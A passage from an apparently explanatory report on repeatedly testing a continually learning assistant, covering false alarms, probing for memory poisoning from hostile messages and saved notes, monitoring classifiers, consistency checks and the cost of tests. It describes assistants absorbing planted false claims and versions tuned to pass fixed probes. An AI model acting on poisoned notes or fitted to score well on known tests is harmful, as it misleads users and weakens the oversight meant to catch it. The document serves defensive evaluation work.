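Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With two updates a day and a 5% false-positive rate, about three of the month's 60 tests would raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating the scores as a continuous series and looking for the point where its behaviour changes, including changes caused by user feedback.

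In live use, the tester no longer has a list of the hostile messages, and fixed probes can detect damage only on the topics they cover. So the tester can sample recent messages and saved notes, write probes about the claims they contain, and compare the live assistant's answers with those of the released version. People then have to check whether each difference comes from a legitimate update or from unwanted content.

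**Large updates.** The full test is needed after a change to the underlying model, the update rule, the filter or the way the system retrieves notes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change to the model, prompts, retrieval or documents. But an operator may not know that a change has occurred, because providers can change a hosted model without changing its version name, as *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) points out. The paper recommends blocking an update until it meets set standards. In its exploratory comparison of model versions, tests aimed at particular risks found declines that overall scores missed.

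After an incident, the operator should save a snapshot before restoring an earlier state, because restoring erases evidence of what the assistant learned. The tester can then look for the messages responsible, add the attack method to the set of known attacks, and run the full test on the repaired version. A near miss, such as a strange answer that one resident reports before it causes harm, should be handled the same way, because other residents may already have received that answer.

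### What repeated tests cost

The full test of the town assistant takes 57,500 replies, or 11,500 for each of five streams. Each stream needs 6,000 replies for the online, frozen and harmless-twin runs, 4,000 for probes of those three copies and the corrected one, and 1,500 for tasks. At an assumed price of two cents a reply, one full test costs $1,150. Running it after each of 60 monthly updates would cost $69,000, while running a short test of 300 replies each time would cost $360. These figures exclude the cost of people to write new attacks and check the judge, which may be more than the cost of the replies.

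Chan considered a more extreme case where every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 versions a day, far too many for people to examine. Chan named two less resource-intensive methods that might still work, one of which is a classifier that checks behaviour while people use the system. In a later version of the talk, Chan noted that classifiers reading a model's internal activations can perform about as well as language models used as classifiers, with a fraction of the compute.

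The other method tests whether related answers stay consistent, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws by day and by night, even if the laws change. If the town assistant gives a closing time for the library, a reminder set for half an hour before closing should match that time. This would catch an assistant that answers correctly but acts on a false note, but not one that had absorbed the false time completely, because its answer and its reminder would agree. Chan did not think either method would be sufficient, and said that researchers had not yet applied them to continual learning.

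Repeated tests can also lose their value because the assistant adapts to them. Probing a copy keeps the assistant from learning directly from the test, but an operator who repeatedly keeps versions that score well and rolls back those that score poorly still fits the assistant to the fixed probes. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a fixed set of probes and a fresh set. The fixed set makes versions comparable, and a widening gap between the two scores would suggest that the operator has tuned the assistant to the fixed set.
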